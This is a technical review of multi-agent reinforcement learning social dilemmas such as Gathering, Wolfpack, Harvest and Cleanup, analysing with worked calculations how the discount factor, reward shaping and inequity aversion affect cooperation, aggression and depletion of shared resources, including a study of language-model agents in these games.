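A patient agent in Gathering should also care about being shot in return. Suppose the rival comes back after 25 steps and takes five steps to tag the attacker, which then collects 0.1 fewer apples per step for the next 25 steps. At γ = 0.99, the attacker loses about 0.45 apples overall, compared with a gain of 1.1 without retaliation. With these numbers, an attack that always provokes this response produces no net gain at any discount factor.

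The threat gives an agent no reason to hold back if its rival will attack anyway. Leibo and colleagues found that two aggressive agents typically took turns tagging each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fired at an aggressive rival had none. Most versions of Gathering that qualified as social dilemmas were therefore Prisoner's Dilemmas.

The agents' design also makes it hard for them to learn to stay peaceful only as long as their rival does. Each agent chooses its action from its current view, with no memory of earlier steps, so an agent that returns from a time-out may see apples and a rival but cannot tell who fired first. The agents in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which did learn a strategy that responds to defection, received both players' previous moves as input. Even they failed to cooperate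 in any run when they acted at random on one move in five, because the strategy was no longer stable. Leibo and colleagues' agents acted at random half as often as that by the end of training, but far more often at the start. Firing rates usually diverged between environments early in training, and later changes almost always increased them.

These agents had a reason to invest in attacking and few ways to make threats that depended on the rival's behavior. The experiment therefore does not show that patient agents prefer conflict even when they can enforce peace.

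### The unexplained result in Wolfpack

The investment argument does not apply to Wolfpack, because a wolf gets its reward sooner by hunting alone than by waiting to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues do not explain why patient wolves hunted alone more often.

The incentives appear to point the other way. If a joint capture gives each wolf twice the reward of a lone capture, a wolf that has cornered the prey should be willing to wait up to 68 steps for its partner at γ = 0.99, but only 6 at γ = 0.9. Waiting also delays any later hunts, but this doesn't reverse the conclusion. Suppose that finding new prey takes L steps, waiting for the partner takes k steps, and a joint capture is worth m lone ones. The value of always waiting, relative to always capturing at once, is

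mγᵏ(1−γᴸ)/(1−γᴸ⁺ᵏ)

This ratio rises with γ. With m = 2, L = 20 and k = 10, it is 0.64 at γ = 0.9 and 1.27 at γ = 0.99, so the myopic wolf should capture the prey alone and the patient one should wait.

The calculation assumes that the prey stays cornered. O'Callaghan and Mannion (2021) note in *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that it is unclear how the prey behaved in the original experiment. If it learned to escape, waiting would have been riskier. That risk alone would not explain why patience made wolves less willing to wait, but the explanation might be that the prey's γ changed along with theirs.

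Patience may also have changed how well the wolves hunted. At γ = 0.9, a capture 30 steps away keeps only 4 per cent of its value, compared with 74 per cent at γ = 0.99. Patient wolves may therefore have learned to chase distant prey directly, with one often arriving well before the other. The measure would count this as more defection even if neither wolf had learned to avoid sharing. The number of captures per episode and the distance between the wolves when a hunt begins would help test this, but the published argument relies on the average number of wolves per capture.

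### Batch size and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied two settings other than the rewards and the discount factor. Each agent learns from a stored batch of recent experience, which they enlarged from 100,000 steps to 1,000,000, or from 100 episodes to 1,000. They also compared two network sizes.

| Setting increased | Aggression in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
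| Discount factor | more | more |
| Batch of stored experience | less | fewer |
| Network size | more | fewer |

They attribute the batch effect to the extra practice that more stored experience gives an agent against the other's behaviour. In Gathering this helps it evade the beam more than it helps it aim, and in Wolfpack it helps the wolves learn to coordinate. A larger network makes the harder behaviour easier to learn. In Gathering that is defection, because hitting a moving rival involves the other player much more than picking apples in peace does. In Wolfpack it is cooperation, because hunting together requires an agent to take account of its partner, while hunting alone is simpler.

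*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's summary of the work for a general audience, shows that the larger networks were more aggressive at every level of apple scarcity. It leaves out the discount factor.

These comparisons show that agents can behave differently even when their incentives are the same. They also make the Wolfpack result harder to explain. If a higher γ mattered mainly because it helped agents learn complicated behaviour with a delayed reward, it should have made the wolves hunt together more, as a larger network did. The simple incentive calculation also predicts more joint hunting. Either something else outweighed both effects, or the measure reflected a change in hunting skill.

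### Patience and destructive fishing

Economists have found the same ambiguity in fisheries, where some fishers use gear that damages the resource. In *When Patience Leads to Destruction*, Janssen, Reuter and colleagues (2017) distinguish two effects of patience on the choice of gear. Under the conservation effect, patient fishers avoid destructive gear because they give more weight to future income losses. Under the disinvestment effect, they are more likely to adopt it because they have a greater capacity to invest. The paper's agent-based model, which simulates many individual fishers, suggests that the type of gear and the severity of the social dilemma determine which effect dominates. Beliefs about the future state of the resource and about how much others will catch can also matter a great deal.

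Using the beam in Gathering is like an investment, since an agent gives up something now for a later benefit. But apples regrow after a fixed delay however many the agents pick, so a patient agent has no stock to protect. Because the game leaves out this motive to conserve, it is a poor guide to games such as Harvest.

The earlier example shows how the two can combine. Suppose the attack, or the gear, brings the same loss and gain as before, but also permanently reduces the agent's income by 0.02 apples per step once the gain ends.

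| γ | Net value of the investment, in apples |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.46 |
| 0.95 | +0.03 |
| 0.97 | +0.26 |
| 0.99 | −0.37 |

The most myopic agent does not invest because the benefit comes too late, and the most patient one does not because the damage lasts too long. Investing is worthwhile only for γ between about 0.95 and 0.987. An experiment that compared 0.9 with 0.97 would correctly show that patience causes destruction for those values, and one that compared 0.97 with 0.99 would correctly show that it prevents destruction for those.

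### How far the result extends

With more than two players, an agent gains less from attacking. In the example, removing one rival from a group of five frees 0.1 apples per step, but the attacker shares them with three others. The attacker's share is worth about 0.53 apples at γ = 0.99, and even without discounting it is worth less than the apple the attacker gave up. An agent that can hold a territory may still gain, as the only armed agent did in Perolat and colleagues' orchard. But a two-player result does not establish how a larger group of patient agents would behave.

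Larger networks might also change the result. Leibo and colleagues present the effects of γ and network size separately, so their results don't show whether patience has the same effect on a more capable agent. An agent with memory could in principle learn to fire only after being attacked, and a higher γ would then strengthen the deterrent as well as the temptation to attack.

No one appears to have published a replication of the discount comparison in either game, or a test of a wide range of γ values. Later work has varied other things. O'Callaghan and Mannion kept γ at 0.99 in a simplified Wolfpack where the prey moves at random. They trained wolves on many weightings of lone and joint captures, which let them make the wolves more or less cooperative afterwards without retraining. Their wolves also lost a little reward on every step, which gave them a reason to hurry apart from the discount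 factor.

In a student project at ETH Zürich (*FoRL Spring 2023 Project Report*), Ji, Qin and Lei (2023) rebuilt both games to test a central planner that gives agents extra reward for cooperating. The planner raised cooperation to 100 per cent in a Prisoner's Dilemma but made no visible difference in Wolfpack or Gathering. Their version of Wolfpack rewards a lone capture with 1 and a joint capture with 5, and penalises the wolves 0.05 for each step without a capture. A wolf that waits 20 steps for its partner therefore loses as much in penalties as it would gain from a lone capture. An experiment that varied γ in this version would have to separate its effect from that of the penalty.

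Repeating the experiment on a small scale should not take long. HumanCompatibleAI's *multi-agent*, a public environment in the style of Gathering, comes with a demonstration agent that takes a couple of minutes to retrain.

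## Harvest and Cleanup: cooperation whose benefit comes late

Gathering has no stock to protect, so patience mainly gave agents a reason to attack. In Harvest and Cleanup, patience also gives them a reason to cooperate. An apple left in place speeds up regrowth and a clean river makes apples grow, but both benefits come tens or hundreds of steps after the sacrifice. Even with a γ of 0.99, agents that each learn only from their own reward mostly do not cooperate in these games.

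### Why selfish agents fail even at γ = 0.99

One reason is that a discount factor of 0.99 gives little weight to rewards late in an episode of 1,000 steps. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained groups of seven agents in Harvest with this discount factor. Selfish agents earned a total of 211 per episode and ate their apples at step 46 on average, so they had stripped the map long before the end. Agents whose reward also increased with the others' rewards earned 744 and ate at step 349 on average.

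The restrained group earned three and a half times as much, but its advantage disappears when rewards are discounted at γ = 0.99. Suppose that each group shared its apples equally and harvested at an even pace until the apples ran out. Counted from the first step of the episode, a selfish agent's share is then worth about 20 apples at γ = 0.99, and a restrained agent's share about 15. At γ = 0.999 the values are about 29 and 77. If the restrained group took more of its apples early, the value of each agent's share at γ = 0.99 could reach about 19, which is still no better than the selfish agent's 20. Under the objective they trained on, the selfish agents lost little or nothing by using up the apples.

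Greater patience would not remove the problem of sharing. An agent that leaves an apple unpicked in Harvest gives up the whole apple but gets only part of the regrowth, and an agent that cleans the river in Cleanup likewise gets only part of the benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that a cleaning trip keeps an agent out of the apple field for 20 steps, during which it would have eaten 0.1 apples per step. The cleaner river then gives the group 0.2 more apples per step for 100 steps, and all the agents share these equally.

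| γ | Value of the trip to the whole group | Cost to the cleaner | Largest group in which the trip pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.88 | none |
| 0.99 | 10.4 | 1.82 | 5 |
| 0.999 | 18.7 | 1.98 | 9 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 20 | 2 | 10, just breaking even |

At γ = 0.9, the cleaning trip is not worthwhile even for an agent alone in the field. A higher γ makes it worthwhile in larger groups, but no discount factor does so in a group of more than ten, because an equal share of the 20 apples the trip brings is then less than the 2 the cleaner gives up.

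The values in the table also hold only if nobody else would have cleaned. In a group of five at γ = 0.99, the cleaner's share of the benefit is worth 2.07 apples, and it loses 1.82 by making the trip. If the agent thinks there is more than a 12 per cent chance that someone else will clean, it should stay in the field. At γ = 0.999 the threshold is 47 per cent. Even a patient agent, which values a clean river highly, does better when another agent cleans it.

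### How a group learns to strip an orchard, and then to stop

Perolat and colleagues trained groups of Harvest agents for thousands of episodes, with a default γ of 0.99. Each agent learned separately, with a deep Q-network about the same size as in Gathering. It chose actions using only its current view, which extended 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. Unlike people who share a fishery, the agents could not talk, bargain or agree on rules.

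The orchard stayed healthy for roughly the first 900 episodes. At first the agents wandered at random, eating whatever apples they came across, and total returns were near their peak. They then learned to head for dense patches of apples and not to fire the time-out beam, which gained them nothing while apples were plentiful.

By about episode 900, all the agents had become so good at harvesting that the apples could not grow back in time. The group's returns fell sharply, and at the worst point the apples ran out about halfway through each episode.

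The recovery began around episode 1,500, when agents learned that in times of scarcity they could use the beam to remove a rival and take the apples it would have eaten. They later fired at one another even when apples were more plentiful. The number of agents in play at any one time fell, while returns and sustainability rose to slightly above their starting levels. In a comparison run without the beam, the agents' final policies were much less sustainable.

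Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a drop in the number of active agents. A removed agent cannot eat for 25 steps, so the others can harvest freely with less risk of exhausting the stock. The earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many removals this takes. If ten empty spots depend on a last apple, an agent with γ = 0.99 does better by leaving it in a group of up to about ten. Bringing the average number of active agents down from twelve to ten would take about 80 removals in a 1,000-step episode, or roughly seven for each agent.

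After 3,000 episodes, Perolat and colleagues estimated the reward an agent got from a policy that uses the beam and from one that does not, for different mixtures of the two policies in the group. Using the beam gave an agent more reward whatever the others did, so everyone firing was the equilibrium. The group's total reward was highest when seven of its members did not fire.

The recovery may also depend on patience. In the Gathering example, removing a rival for 25 steps gained more reward than it gave up at γ = 0.99, but not at γ = 0.9. If the same holds in Harvest, myopic agents would have less reason both to spare apples and to drive one another away. They might strip the orchard and then never learn the behaviour that allowed it to recover. Perolat and colleagues did not test this prediction.

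Training length also affects the results, separately from γ. With the same agents on the same map, a researcher would have reported a healthy commons after 500 episodes, a tragedy of the commons after 1,400, and a recovery after 4,000.

### Walls and private territory

Harvest agents conserve apples better when they can keep others away from them. When only one of the twelve agents had the beam, it kept the others away by patrolling a territory. Perolat and colleagues then asked whether the shape of the map could have a similar effect when all twelve had the beam. They built four maps with the apples in separate regions. In the standard map, each region had walls and a single entrance. In a variation, the apples in one corner stood closer together and so grew back faster. Of the other two maps, one had more entrances and the other had no interior walls.

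Inequality was higher on the maps where an agent could easily guard a region. The first agent to learn to guard one took most of the rewards for a long time. On the standard map the other agents eventually caught up, but on the map with one richer corner they never did. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

An agent that owns a walled territory has the same incentive to conserve apples as a lone harvester, so walls can partly substitute for a higher γ. Under the original regrowth rules, an effective horizon of 20 steps can be long enough for a sole owner to leave the last apple, but it is far too short for one of twelve agents sharing an orchard. An agent with that horizon might therefore conserve apples in its own territory but strip a shared orchard. However, it must first secure the territory, which takes an investment that myopic agents tend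 to avoid.

### Inequity aversion as an early warning

Hughes and colleagues took a different approach and changed what the agents wanted. They used groups of five in both games, and their selfish agents failed to reach a good collective outcome in either. Their alternative comes from a model in behavioural economics, in which people dislike having less than others and, usually to a smaller degree, dislike having more. The agent's reward becomes

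uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's ordinary reward, and e is a running total of an agent's recent rewards. The first penalty applies when others are ahead and acts like envy. The second applies when the agent itself is ahead and acts like guilt. The running total is necessary because two agents rarely eat at the same step, and it fades over time:

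eᵗ = γλeᵗ⁻¹ + rᵗ

where λ is a separate setting between 0 and 1. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Each penalty worked well in only one of the two games. In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them learned to remove large amounts of waste regularly, and the group's return was high. Envy did not help there, because a fine may discourage an agent from sitting in the apple field but does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, while envy brought a large one even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others as they over-harvested, and they learned to hold back, but the group lost a great deal of reward to the fines.

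The numbers needed differ because the penalties work differently. Hughes and colleagues illustrate guilt with a simple model of the short term, in which a defector earns d, a cooperator earns less, c, and x of the N agents cooperate. A defector is ahead of the group average by (d−c)x/N. If guilt costs it a times that lead, it earns

d − a(d−c)x/N

which falls below c once x/N exceeds 1/a. With a = 2, cooperation sustains itself only when more than half the group already cooperates. Cleanup agents can get there because their early behaviour includes a good deal of cleaning. In Harvest the first thing they learn is to over-harvest. An envious agent does not need company, since it can fine a defector on its own, but there must be defectors for it to fine.

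Guilty agents are also easy to exploit, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. A selfish agent in their midst can eat while they clean.

### Can a prompt signal replace a long horizon?

Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion works mainly by helping agents connect actions with their consequences, a problem known as credit assignment. The damage from over-harvesting appears long after the act, so agents learn the connection from experience slowly and unreliably. A penalty for being ahead, or a fine from an envious neighbour, arrives almost at once and serves as what they call an "early warning system". When they delayed the penalty as a test, its benefit disappeared in both games.

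If that is right, an agent with a short horizon might cooperate as well as a patient one. The fines in Harvest support this. A fine subtracts 50 from its target's reward, so at γ = 0.9 a certain fine outweighs the apple that provoked it even if it arrives 37 steps later. A fine that comes after ten steps outweighs the apple if the target expects it with a probability above 6 per cent. Apples in the same game take an average of 20 to 200 steps to regrow, so an agent with γ = 0.9 would barely take regrowth into account.

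The envious agent does not need much patience either. Suppose all the others are at least as well off as it is. Firing lowers its reward by 1 and puts it 1 further behind the three agents it does not hit. With α = 5 and λ close to 1, firing is worthwhile once the target is a little over three recent apples ahead, whether γ is 0.9 or 0.99.

Guilt is more sensitive to γ, because γ also sets how fast the running total fades. An agent that is ahead of everyone and eats one more apple incurs a total discounted penalty of β/(1−γ²λ). With β = 0.05 and λ = 1, the penalty is 2.5 apples at γ = 0.99, so the agent should leave the apple. At γ = 0.9 the penalty is only 0.26 apples, so the agent should eat the apple. The break-even γ is about 0.975. Lowering γ alone would therefore weaken the agent's guilt as well as its foresight. To preserve the guilt, a developer would have to raise β or let the total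 fade at a rate unrelated to γ.

Hughes and colleagues did not train inequity-averse agents at a shorter horizon and do not state which γ they used, so their experiments do not show whether inequity aversion can sustain cooperation when γ is lower. They did establish that the timing of the inequity-aversion signal matters. Cooperation in Harvest could plausibly survive a short horizon if other agents punish defectors promptly and heavily. The case is weaker in Cleanup. Guilt immediately makes eating apples less attractive, but the reason to clean is still that others will have more apples later.

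These agents would also be cooperating because a designer made at least some of them care about other agents' rewards, not because they foresee the loss of the orchard. The agents that care must be able to observe those rewards.

### Later methods also change the reward

Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Mohamed and colleagues retrained the inequity-averse agent with PPO, an actor-critic method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. In Cleanup with five agents, the selfish group earned 248 and the inequity-averse group earned 964. In Harvest with seven agents, the inequity-averse group ended at −1,935, and only fines can make the total negative. The 95 per cent interval was about ±4,600, so the outcome varied widely between runs.

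Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) used groups of only two agents in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. In their Harvest, inequity-averse agents together earned 0.43 per step, slightly less than the 0.49 earned by selfish agents. In a harder Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, inequity-averse agents earned 0.14 and selfish agents 0.12. In all ten Cleanup runs with selfish agents, one agent cleaned and the other only ate. This fits the arithmetic on group size, since a cleaner keeps far more of the benefit when sharing it with one other agent than with four.

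Both groups of researchers traced part of the problem to the running total, which records only past rewards. An agent that has just cleaned the river has a low total even though apples are about to grow for it, while an agent that has just eaten an apple has a high one. Mohamed and colleagues found that when they combined the true rewards with a strong guilt penalty, the agents stopped eating.

Wei and colleagues replaced past rewards with discounted future returns. Their agents value the other agent's return as well as their own and prefer the two to be equal. These agents earned 0.31 per step in the harder Cleanup and 0.72 in Harvest, much more than either the selfish or the inequity-averse agents. Both agents cleaned in nine of the ten Cleanup runs.

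Mohamed and colleagues made a similar change in a method where agents never observe each other's rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward, applies it to what it sees the others do, and adds an estimate of what each of them is about to earn. Inequity-averse agents with this addition earned 1,353 in Cleanup, and the poorest earned 252. Agents that received the others' true rewards as a bonus earned 1,530, but two of the five did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing.

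The forecast is a discounted value estimate, so the version that includes it again depends on the agent's horizon, and also on what the agent can see. When Mohamed and colleagues cut each agent's view to a 15-by-15 window, the inequity-averse agents with the forecast stopped cooperating, and removing the forecast partly restored cooperation. The later evidence therefore only partly supports the idea that an immediate signal can replace foresight. In Cleanup, the signal worked better once the agents could also look ahead.

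As a control in the Harvest experiment, Mohamed and colleagues rescaled each agent's own reward, using no information about the others, and the group's return rose from 211 to 302. Multiplying every reward by a constant does not change which behaviour is best, at any γ, so the improvement must have come from the effect of rescaling on learning. Some of the gains from methods that change the reward may come the same way.

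Two papers from one French research group go further and alter the objective as a whole. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, have each agent maximise the logarithm of its own expected return plus α times the logarithms of the others', which favours even outcomes. In a one-shot social dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when α is at least

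(log T − log R)/(log R − log S)

With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, the required weight is 0.26. The discount factor has no effect because the game has no later rounds.

In a game with many steps the discount factor reappears, because the expected returns inside the logarithms are discounted. The same is true of the method in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), which trains all the agents on one shared measure of fairness. The paper reports higher total reward and fairer outcomes in Cleanup and Harvest than the same kind of algorithm gets by maximising the plain sum of returns. Both methods measure fairness from the first step of an episode. At γ = 0.9, an apple eaten at step 50 adds only 0.005 to an agent's expected return, so the agents would share the rewards of the first few dozen steps fairly and ignore the rest.

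### Language model agents that could explain the dilemma

Language model agents offer a partial check on the effect of discounting, because no discount factor limits how far ahead they can plan in these games. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues tested eight models, each in teams of five copies, on three randomly drawn versions of each game. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps, and each agent carried written notes from one trial to the next.

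In Cleanup, almost every model improved from the first trial to the second, as the agents worked out which tools removed which waste. After that, fewer and fewer agents cleaned. One agent explained in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Because agents saw only their own apples, a good trial looked like the result of good harvesting, and some cleaned less in the next one.

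In Harvest, every team ate its last apple before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, kept the orchard alive much longer than the others because its agents worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow. It did best in the second trial. From the third trial onwards, almost all its agents concluded that waiting was not worthwhile, and one noted, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

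If rivals will soon take the apples, that conclusion is correct no matter how patient the agent is. The agents had learned that their companions, which were copies of the same model, would take them soon.

Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the cleaning, and the team collected more apples than any uniform team except the one made up of Claude Opus 5.5 alone. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned much less than it had among its copies. In Harvest, it stopped holding back, and the orchard ran out as early as it did for the weaker models. One agent can provide a public good for everyone, but it can't protect a shared stock from four others who are eating it. The study used only three versions of each game and did not train the agents on the games' rewards, so the results do not carry over directly to reinforcement learners. They do suggest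 that understanding the long-term consequences is not enough to sustain cooperation.

### What a fixed discount factor hides

The table lists the settings of the studies that report separate results for selfish agents, along with those of OpenSocialJax. A3C and A2C are both actor-critic methods. The totals are per episode, and those for Wei and colleagues are their per-step figures multiplied by 1,000.

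| Study | Game | Algorithm | γ | Episode length (steps) | Agents | Result for selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues, 2017 | Harvest | deep Q-network | 0.99, and 0.9 in one comparison | 1,000 | 12 | depleted the stock, then recovered by removing one another |
| Hughes and colleagues, 2018 | both | A3C | not stated | 1,000 in Harvest | 5 | poor collective outcome in both games |
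| Wei and colleagues, 2022 | Cleanup, harder version | A2C | not stated | 1,000 | 2 | 120, against 310 with the new reward |
| Wei and colleagues, 2022 | Harvest | A2C | not stated | 1,000 | 2 | 490, against 720 |
| Mohamed and colleagues, 2026 | Cleanup | PPO | 0.99 | 1,000 | 5 | 248, against 1,530 with a bonus for others' rewards |
| Mohamed and colleagues, 2026 | Harvest | PPO | 0.99 | 1,000 | 7 | 211, against 744 |
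| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | both | none (language models) | no effect | up to 400 per trial | 5 | every orchard ran out, and fewer agents cleaned over time |

The default γ is 0.99 in every one of these studies that states it, and Altmann and colleagues also used 0.99 in Harvest. Learning rates and the weights on other agents' rewards have received far more attention than γ. Mohamed and colleagues tried 108 combinations of settings in five-agent Cleanup but used the same γ in all of them. They varied the rollout length, the number of steps an agent collects before each update, and chose 256 from 128, 256 and 512.

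None of these studies reports a sweep of γ in either game. The closest is an appendix in which Perolat and colleagues plot the returns of Harvest agents with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 against the number of each type in the group. They do not discuss the result in the text. Two values are too few to locate a threshold, and results from a mixed group do not reliably predict those from a uniform one, because a patient agent among myopic ones has little reason to leave apples that its neighbours will eat.

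The common finding that selfish agents fail in Harvest and Cleanup comes from agents that look ahead about 100 steps in a game of 1,000. It is unclear whether they would do better at γ = 0.999, where the discounted value of a steady harvest rises well above that of a quick one. They also might not do worse at 0.9, because a group that already strips the map by about step 100 has little left to lose. Each of the reward-changing methods improved on selfish agents in at least one setting, but it is also unclear how much of the benefit would remain at a shorter horizon.

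Comparing the rows does not isolate the effect of γ, because the studies also differ in algorithm, map and regrowth rule. Wei and colleagues' two selfish agents, for example, earned more than twice as much in Harvest as Mohamed and colleagues' seven. A more informative experiment would train uniform groups at several values of γ between 0.9 and 0.999, each with and without the time-out beam. Without the beam, any change would come mainly from restraint in harvesting, while with it, a lower γ might also stop agents from learning to drive one another away. Comparing the two conditions could separate these effects.

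## Small resource games in which the discount factor is varied

The Harvest and Cleanup studies mostly fix γ at 0.99, so they cannot show where its effect begins or ends. Researchers have varied γ much more finely in games with only two states, such as a healthy and a degraded environment. These games leave out movement, regrowth and the limits of an agent's view, but they are simple enough that researchers can calculate the γ at which the incentives change in a few lines of algebra. They can then run a learning rule at many values of γ to see whether its behaviour changes at the same point.

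### Learning equations without chance

Two runs of Q-learning at the same γ can end differently by chance, because each agent learns from the moves it happens to make. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) removes this randomness by having agents play infinitely many steps with fixed policies before each update, which replaces sampled rewards with exact averages. The policies then follow fixed equations, so the same starting policies always lead to the same result.

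If X(a) is the probability that an agent takes action a in a given state, each update is

X(a) ← X(a)·exp(αβδ(a)) / Σ X(b)·exp(αβδ(b))

where the sum runs over all the actions b. Here α is the learning rate and β sets how strongly the agent favours actions that it values more highly. The error δ(a) is the difference between what the action turned out to be worth and the agent's earlier estimate. Suppose αβ = 1 and the error is higher by 1 for defecting than for cooperating. An agent that chose the two equally often will then defect 73 per cent of the time after one update.

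For Q-learning, the error is

δ(a) = (1−γ)R(a) + γM(a) − ln X(a)/β

R(a) is the expected reward, and M(a) is the expected value of the best action in the next state. The last term is largest for actions that the agent rarely takes, so it pulls the policy back towards random choice. Barfuss and colleagues also derived equations for SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best one, and for an actor-critic method. The SARSA equation has the same last term, but the actor-critic equation doesn't. All three rules multiply rewards by 1−γ, so a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 1 at every γ.

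### Taking turns in a two-state Prisoner's Dilemma

The test game has two agents and two states, with these payoffs:

| State | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Its victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

If the agents choose the same action, the game moves to the other state with probability 0.1. If they choose different actions, it moves with probability 0.9. The agents see the current state but remember nothing else.

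Agents in this game earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. If one agent exploits the other in state 1 and gives way to it in state 2, the game keeps switching between the states and each agent averages 5 per step, compared with 3.5 if both always cooperate and 1.5 if both always defect. Cooperating in this game means giving way when it is the other agent's turn, so Barfuss and colleagues call the game a challenge of coordination more than of cooperation.

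The payoffs determine how patient an agent must be to give way. In state 1, the agent whose turn it is to lose earns 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. But cooperating raises the chance of moving to state 2, where it will earn 10, from 0.1 to 0.9. Under turn-taking, being in state 2 instead of state 1 is worth 10/(1+0.8γ) to this agent, so it should give way if

0.8γ · 10/(1+0.8γ) > 2

which holds when γ is above 0.3125. The agent that gives way in state 2 loses only 1 by doing so, and its threshold is 0.139. Turn-taking is therefore an equilibrium above 0.3125.

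Always defecting is also an equilibrium for γ up to 0.625. Above that, an agent facing a defector in state 2 does better by cooperating, because this helps move the game to state 1, where mutual defection gives a higher reward. Between 0.3125 and 0.625, both outcomes are stable, and the incentives alone do not determine which one the agents will learn.

Barfuss and colleagues examined γ = 0.45, which is in that range. With β = 5, the actor-critic learners settled on exact turn-taking from one starting policy and on constant defection from another. The SARSA learners averaged almost 5 from both starting policies, and the Q-learners averaged clearly less than 5. The game, γ and the starting policies were the same for all three, so the differences came from the learning rules.

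Barfuss and colleagues then varied γ with α = 0.2 and β = 5, again from two starting points. In one, the agents began with a very slight tendency to take turns. Agent 1 cooperated with probability 0.51 in state 1 and 0.49 in state 2, and agent 2 did the reverse. From this start, all three rules led to constant defection at low γ and towards turn-taking above a critical value. They plot the critical value without giving a number for it. The payoffs suggest a minimum of about 0.3125, although agents that explore need not switch at exactly that point. The actor-critic learners changed in two steps as γ rose. Agent 2 first began to give way in state 2. At a slightly higher γ, agent 1 began to give way in state 1, where doing so loses twice as much payoff.

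From the other starting point, where both agents cooperated with probability 0.5 in both states, no learner came close to turn-taking at any γ. This is probably because the two agents have the same payoffs, settings and starting policy, so without randomness they receive identical updates and always behave alike, while turn-taking requires them to behave differently.

This failure is fragile. Barfuss and colleagues also computed the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is positive when small differences in the starting policies grow over time. From the even start, it was positive at exactly those values of γ where the uneven start led to turn-taking. Ordinary learners always differ a little because their experience is random, and at these values of γ their differences would tend to grow. The dependence on the starting policy at γ = 0.45 is more robust because both outcomes are equilibria there.

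### Why cooperation fell again near γ = 1

Among the Q and SARSA learners that did take turns, the probability of giving way dropped as γ approached 1. Very patient agents have no reason to cooperate less in this game, since an agent has more to gain by giving way at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.5.

The equations point to the learning rule. Once a Q or SARSA learner has settled, the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities of cooperating and defecting equals β times the difference in the value of the two actions. That difference includes the factor 1−γ. As γ approaches 1 the factor shrinks to zero, the actions come to look almost equally good, and the agent chooses between them nearly at random. If everyone otherwise kept to the turn-taking pattern, the agent in state 1 would give way with these probabilities:

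| γ | Gain from giving way, before scaling | Gain after scaling by 1−γ | Probability of giving way, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| 0.65 | 1.42 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 2.19 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 2.42 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

The unscaled gain rises steadily with γ, while the probability peaks near 0.65 and then falls towards one half. With β = 250, the probability at γ = 0.99 would be above 0.99. An ordinary Q-learner, which does not scale its rewards, would not show this fall. From the even start, the Q and SARSA learners cooperated slightly more as γ approached 1 because the same effect moved them from defection towards random choice.

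Barfuss and colleagues used β = 250 in a further test, with a game in which mutual cooperation is the goal. SARSA learners that started out equally likely to cooperate or defect learned to cooperate if γ was high enough. They did not learn to cooperate when they repeatedly played either state's game on its own. The agents have no memory, so they cannot retaliate in a single-state game. With two states, a patient agent has a reason not to make the environment worse by defecting.

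### A public good that can collapse

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to climate change. Its game, the ecological public good, has a prosperous state and a degraded one. In the prosperous state, each agent can contribute c to a public good, and the contributions are multiplied by r and shared equally. The environment collapses with probability q times the fraction of agents who defect. In the degraded state, every agent receives a payoff of m per step, whatever it does, and the environment recovers with probability p per step.

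*Dynamic Interactions* (Barfuss, 2024), a chapter of a university course, gives exact formulas for two agents. Each step is a year. A cooperator contributes c = 5, and contributions are multiplied by r = 1.2 and split equally. If both agents defect, collapse takes an average of 50 years (q = 0.02), and recovery then takes an average of 10,000 (p = 0.0001). In a prosperous year without a collapse, two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and a lone defector earns 3 while its partner loses 2. Taken one year at a time, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

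To see when a cooperator's partner should cooperate too, suppose the partner defects for one year. With probability 0.99 nothing happens to the environment, and it earns 3 instead of 1. With probability 0.01 the environment collapses, and the partner gets m instead of 1 in that year and, ignoring the tiny chance of recovery, in every later one. Cooperating is better if

0.01 · (1−m)/(1−γ) > 0.99 · 2

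that is, if the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is longer than 198/(1−m) years. With m = −5, this is 33 years, or γ > 0.970.

An agent whose partner defects needs more patience. The partner's defection will probably cause a collapse at some point anyway, so the agent's restraint only delays it. Cooperation is then better if

−m/(1−0.98γ) > 198

For m = −5 the threshold is 0.995, an effective horizon of 190 years. An agent should cooperate with a cooperator if it discounts the future by less than about 3.1 per cent a year, and cooperate whatever the other agent does if it discounts by less than about 0.5 per cent.

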